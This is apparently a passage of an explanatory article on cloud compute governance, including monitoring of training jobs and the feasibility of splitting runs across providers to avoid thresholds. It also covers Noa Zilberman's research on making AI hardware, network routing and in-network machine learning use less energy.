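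Unveil's monitoring added little overhead. A training job on a two-GPU machine took about 1 per cent longer with it running, and collecting the readings used about 1.3 per cent of the processor's capacity. In runs with a deliberate fault, only 40 per cent of the flagged windows matched the expected fingerprint, though none of those flagged in healthy runs matched a known fault. The researchers could not fully measure accuracy because they had no independent record of which windows each fault had affected.

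The most useful finding for governance is that a provider can take detailed readings continuously, with little overhead and without entering the guest. Unveil can also trace a problem to its cause from indirect readings. When the researchers placed a communication program on the wrong processor, the fingerprints involved GPU and storage readings, but Unveil could still trace them to the misplaced program.

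But the researchers did not test whether Unveil could distinguish training from inference, and it isn't designed to. It has to work whatever the customer is running, so it should ignore normal changes in activity. Only 1 per cent of the windows it flagged overlapped with a change of phase in the job. A classifier for regulators would need to recognise many of the differences that Unveil ignores. The tests also did not include a production cloud or customers who were trying to hide something. The test programs ran in containers, and a provider may see less of what happens inside a virtual machine. A provider could perhaps train a classifier on the same readings, but it would need new labelled data and new tests.

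### Training split across providers

A provider can monitor only its own machines. It can fairly easily add up the computing used by a training run that a customer splits among its data centres, but if the customer splits the run among several companies, each may see only what looks like an ordinary job.

Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold would be difficult to avoid by splitting a workload among providers. They note that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, just above what today's models need, the next generation would need about 10²⁷. To keep every part below the threshold, a developer would have to use more than ten providers. Few companies have enough capacity for even one part, and coordinating so many without anyone noticing would be harder still.

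The argument assumes that regulators keep the threshold close to the frontier, and that better algorithms don't let developers make the next advance with much less compute. It also assumes that each provider can recognise all of a customer's accounts. Most importantly, it applies only to a developer who wants the full tenfold increase. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is also above the threshold, but a developer would need only three providers to divide it.

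Splitting a training run among cloud providers used to be inefficient because the servers had to communicate constantly. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer methods that exchange data less often make this significantly more feasible, although it is unclear how likely anyone is to try it. Providers could look for signs of it in the amount of data a customer's machines exchange with outside addresses, but this would be difficult unless they shared information with each other. Heim and colleagues had already proposed a secure system for such sharing, but warned that it would involve commercial secrets and might conflict with competition law.

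*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts more weight on measures outside the cloud companies. It rates chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, and ordinary intelligence and police work among the most effective responses, and describes monitoring Internet traffic as likely to fail against a determined and skilled developer.

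## Making AI and networks use less energy

In the 2026 University of Oxford profile, Zilberman said that AI is not currently sustainable and that she was working on fixing it. She said AI systems need so much power that there isn't enough to run all the computing people need. According to the profile, by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a fridge, could at its peak draw as much electricity as 65 homes.

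### The thousandfold project

The largest of her projects, GLASS, aims to make AI systems 1,000 times cheaper to run. About 25 researchers and academics are working on hardware that uses less power, systems that waste less of it, more efficient algorithms, and ways to choose where and when to run a workload to reduce emissions. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body, funds the project. In 2024, ARIA divided about £50 million among twelve projects with the same goal.

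GLASS is meant to cut the time accelerators spend waiting for data from one another. According to the University of Oxford's *GLASS*, the team wants to put hundreds or thousands of accelerators in a single server and connect them with light sent through glass. A server with that many chips would also need new designs for memory, power supply, cooling and recovery from failures.

The stated goal has changed since the project began. The University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware* (2024) described a single computer card with everything needed to train a frontier model, but the project's current page describes a system for inference.

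The team has not yet announced any reduction in cost. Most of the work is "still under wraps", and the papers on the University of Oxford project page address parts of the problem. One covers memory that combines fast chips with flash storage for language models, another compares electronic and optical links, and a third is by the four researchers who built Unveil.

ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an account of the whole programme from September, also treats the thousandfold reduction as a target. It explains that an improvement in one component may disappear once engineers assess the whole rack, including its memory, network, power and cooling. Commercial hardware is also improving, so ARIA now keeps comparing the new technologies with what is on the market. A system 1,000 times cheaper than 2024 machines would have a smaller advantage over those on sale when it was finished.

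### Sending traffic where electricity is cleaner

Zilberman's work with Sawsan El-Zahr on the emissions of networks has more results to show. It relies on carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a grid gets half its power from renewables, 20 per cent from coal and 30 per cent from gas, its carbon intensity is:

0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 937 + 0.3 × 394 ≈ 306 grams per kilowatt-hour

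The emissions from running a router vary by place and hour. Scotland has a lot of wind power and London often depends on gas, so the same router causes fewer emissions in Scotland.

Routers normally choose the path with the lowest total weight, where the operator sets the weight of each link. In *Exploring the Benefits of Carbon-Aware Routing*, El-Zahr, Gunning and Zilberman replaced these weights with measures of energy and carbon. They simulated BT's UK network, which has 1,008 nodes, and GEANT, a 46-node network that links European research institutions. They compared this with standard routing over the same equipment.

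The best measure for BT's network combined carbon intensity with the extra power a router uses for each unit of traffic, and it cut daytime emissions by 3.71 per cent. Much of the traffic had to pass through London whichever measure was used, because London is at the centre of the network.

The researchers then added an algorithm called CATE, which also switches off links. It looks for a link with little traffic and high emissions, and turns it off if the network stays connected, the other links can carry the load and total emissions fall. It repeats this until it can't reduce emissions any further. CATE cut emissions by up to 17.96 per cent on BT's network in the daytime and 9.68 per cent on GEANT, which has fewer spare links. It saved less on BT in the evening, when people mostly stream video from nearby caches and the data travels too short a distance for there to be alternative routes.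 In *Carbon-Intelligent Content Scheduling in CDNs*, El-Zahr, Nathan and Zilberman therefore propose filling the caches when electricity is cleaner.

These savings depend heavily on how much power a router uses when idle, because rerouting only affects the power that varies with traffic. In the simulated routers, idle power was an eighth of the maximum. But in the three real switches, from different manufacturers, that El-Zahr and Zilberman measured in *From Measurement to Emissions*, it was 72 to 83 per cent. El-Zahr and colleagues had found that the savings shrink as the idle share grows, so the savings they reported are probably too high for a network built from switches like these. They also concluded that manufacturers need to reduce idle power.

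The measurements produced a simple formula for a switch's power draw:

power = idle power + a × data rate + b × packet rate

The constants *a* and *b* differ between switch models. El-Zahr and Zilberman fitted them using artificial traffic and tested the formula on recorded Internet traffic, where it explained more than 96 per cent of the variation in power. An operator can therefore estimate a switch's emissions from its existing counters, without a power meter.

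According to the profile, power-proportional network devices, which use power in proportion to demand, cut carbon emissions from Internet traffic by up to 28 per cent. The profile cites no source for this figure, which is well above CATE's best result. The number 28 also appears in the switch measurements, but there it is the percentage of one switch's maximum power that varies with traffic.

Devices that draw power in proportion to their load would save more energy when lightly used than when busy. One of the measured switches draws 134 watts when idle and 180 at full load. At 20 per cent load it would draw about 143 watts. A perfectly proportional switch with the same maximum would draw 36 watts, a saving of 75 per cent, but at full load it would save nothing. A figure of 28 per cent for a whole network is therefore plausible, but it can't be checked without knowing the load and equipment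 it assumes.

### Running small models inside switches

In-network machine learning saves energy by running models on network devices that are already switched on. A programmable switch reads each packet's header, looks up the values in a series of tables and carries out the matching action, such as sending the packet to a certain port. In *Do Switches Dream of Machine Learning?*, Xiong and Zilberman showed how to translate a trained model into such tables.

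A decision tree, for example, consists of simple questions, such as whether a packet is longer than 200 bytes. One table can convert every possible length into a code, and a second can convert the packet's destination. A third then converts each pair of codes into a verdict, such as "attack" or "normal". The switch only has to look up values, which is essential because switches of this kind can't multiply or handle decimal fractions.

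Models that run on a network switch have to be small, because a switch chip has some hundreds of megabits of memory and perhaps 12 or 20 processing stages, according to Zheng and Zilberman in *In-Network Machine Learning*. They describe models of up to 20 decision trees and a demonstration that reached 4.8 billion decisions a second. For harder tasks, the switch can classify the clear cases and pass the rest to a larger model on a server. The approach suits jobs such as spotting attacks in network traffic, but a large language model is far too big to run on a switch.

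The profile puts the saving at about 1 GWh a year when one such device replaces multiple server racks, again without a source. Zheng and Zilberman mention tenfold gains in power efficiency from in-network computing but give no annual figure. Saving 1 GWh a year means cutting a constant draw of about 114 kilowatts. The switches El-Zahr and Zilberman measured drew at most 328 watts, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from turning off the racks. If each rack drew 20 kilowatts, the switch would have to replace about six of them. A company that uses racks of servers just to classify traffic could do this if a small model is accurate enough and the company actually turns the servers off.

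### Prompts instead of pictures

*The Small World Web of AI* (Zilberman and Jackson, 2025) presents a working prototype of a website that sends written prompts instead of stock photographs, so that the visitor's own device generates the pictures. The idea began as an undergraduate project. The browser and server first check whether they both support the method, and the server sends ordinary files if the browser doesn't. In one test, a page with 49 landscape photographs shrank from 1,400 kilobytes to about 9, but generating the pictures took 49 seconds on a workstation and more than five minutes on a laptop.

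The energy results were poor. Zilberman and Jackson used the telecoms company Telefónica's average of 0.038 watt-hours per megabyte to estimate the energy needed to send a large image. The table uses the same average for the other items.

| Item | Sending it (Wh) | Generating it on a laptop (Wh) | Generating it on a workstation (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium image | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
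| Large image | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 250 words of text | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Generating a large image on the workstation took about 40 times as much energy as sending it, and generating it on the laptop took about 180 times as much. The real gap is probably wider, since most of a network's power use doesn't depend on traffic and would continue if the image were never sent. Zilberman and Jackson say the method "does not save energy" at present, though they expect faster models and more efficient chips to change this.

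They also point to the carbon emitted in making storage drives, about 6 to 7 kilograms per terabyte. This could add up to millions of kilograms across the largest web companies' storage, but for a single large image it is less than a thousandth of a gram per stored copy. Generating that image once on the workstation emits about 0.04 grams, at 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or about 50 times as much. The carbon saved on storage would therefore exceed the carbon emitted by generating images only for those that websites store in many places and people rarely view.

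### Whether savings lead to more use

Making something more efficient usually makes it cheaper, and people may then use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Economists call this the rebound effect. In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) apply it to data centres. They accept that efficiency gains are real but object when companies present them as proof that AI is becoming sustainable.

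Gujral and colleagues suggest five tests for efficiency claims: whether total consumption is falling or only consumption per task; whether the figures include manufacturing, water and waste; whether the savings are used for further growth; whether the burden has just moved elsewhere; and whether any binding rule limits total consumption. In the sustainability reports of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix, they found efficiency gains alongside continued expansion, and no credible cap on demand.

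GLASS is open to this objection because its team hopes that a cheaper server will let more researchers do frontier AI research. Even if the energy for each task fell a thousandfold, total energy use would rise if people ran more than 1,000 times as many tasks. Zilberman and Jackson count lower energy costs for content providers among the attractions of the prompt-based web, but it would move the work to visitors' devices. Gujral and colleagues warn that running AI on people's own devices can also drain batteries and lead people to replace the devices sooner.

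El-Zahr and colleagues quote figures for Telefónica that show how growth can cancel out gains in efficiency. Between 2015 and 2022, the company's energy use per unit of traffic fell by 87 per cent, but traffic grew by 637.6 per cent, to about 7.4 times its earlier level. Together, these figures imply that total energy use fell by only about 4 per cent. Efficiency may not have caused the growth, since traffic would probably have increased anyway. The company's emissions fell by 80.5 per cent over the same period, which suggests that most of the reduction came from cleaner electricity.

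Zilberman doesn't discuss the rebound effect in the profile. Her remark that there isn't enough power for all the computing people need implies unmet demand, in which case users would probably use much of any energy saved for more computing. She could reasonably reply that wider access is worth the energy, but that would be a defence of using more energy and wouldn't make AI sustainable. The rebound effect is less of a problem for her routing research, because sending data through a region with cleaner electricity doesn't make it cheaper to send more.

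### Cheaper computing and regulation

Heim and colleagues list information on the environmental impact of AI computing among the possible uses of providers' records. Providers already measure power draw, so they have much of the data, but they would still need a rule for dividing the power of shared equipment among customers. El-Zahr and Zilberman found that the choice of rule can reverse the result for network traffic. Sending a file faster makes the transfer look cleaner if a switch's idle power is split equally among the transfers in progress, but can make it look dirtier if that power is split by data rate. In July 2026, El-Zahr, Schooler and colleagues proposed a method in *Flow-Level Carbon Emissions Tracing for Packet Networks*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document for discussion among network engineers. Dividing power should be less of a problem for the largest AI customers,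 who usually have whole servers to themselves.

Making computing a thousand times cheaper would also affect the thresholds that decide which customers a provider has to check, though this is inference, because nobody has built such a system. Cheaper hardware wouldn't reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, as better algorithms can, so it wouldn't help the model stay below a fixed threshold. But more people could pay for a training run of, say, 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 the University of Oxford put the cost of training the largest models at more than £100 million. A thousandth of that is £100,000, which many small companies and university departments could afford. Martin Booth, who leads the project's work on optics, said these two groups would be able to train frontier models if the project succeeds.

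A regulator could then have thousands of customers to check instead of a few dozen. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but would also exempt training runs that the rules now cover. The cost of the checks would also be harder to justify, because they would no longer apply only to customers with tens of millions of dollars to spend.

Some customers might buy the machines instead of renting them, so no cloud provider would be involved. Packing accelerators into one server would also hide some of the traffic between servers that helps a provider recognise training. But at the speed Heim and colleagues estimate for the H100, a server with 1,000 accelerators would need almost 15 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer would still have to link about 60 such servers to finish in 90 days. If GLASS makes only inference cheaper, as its current description suggests, the cost of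 reaching a training threshold may hardly change.
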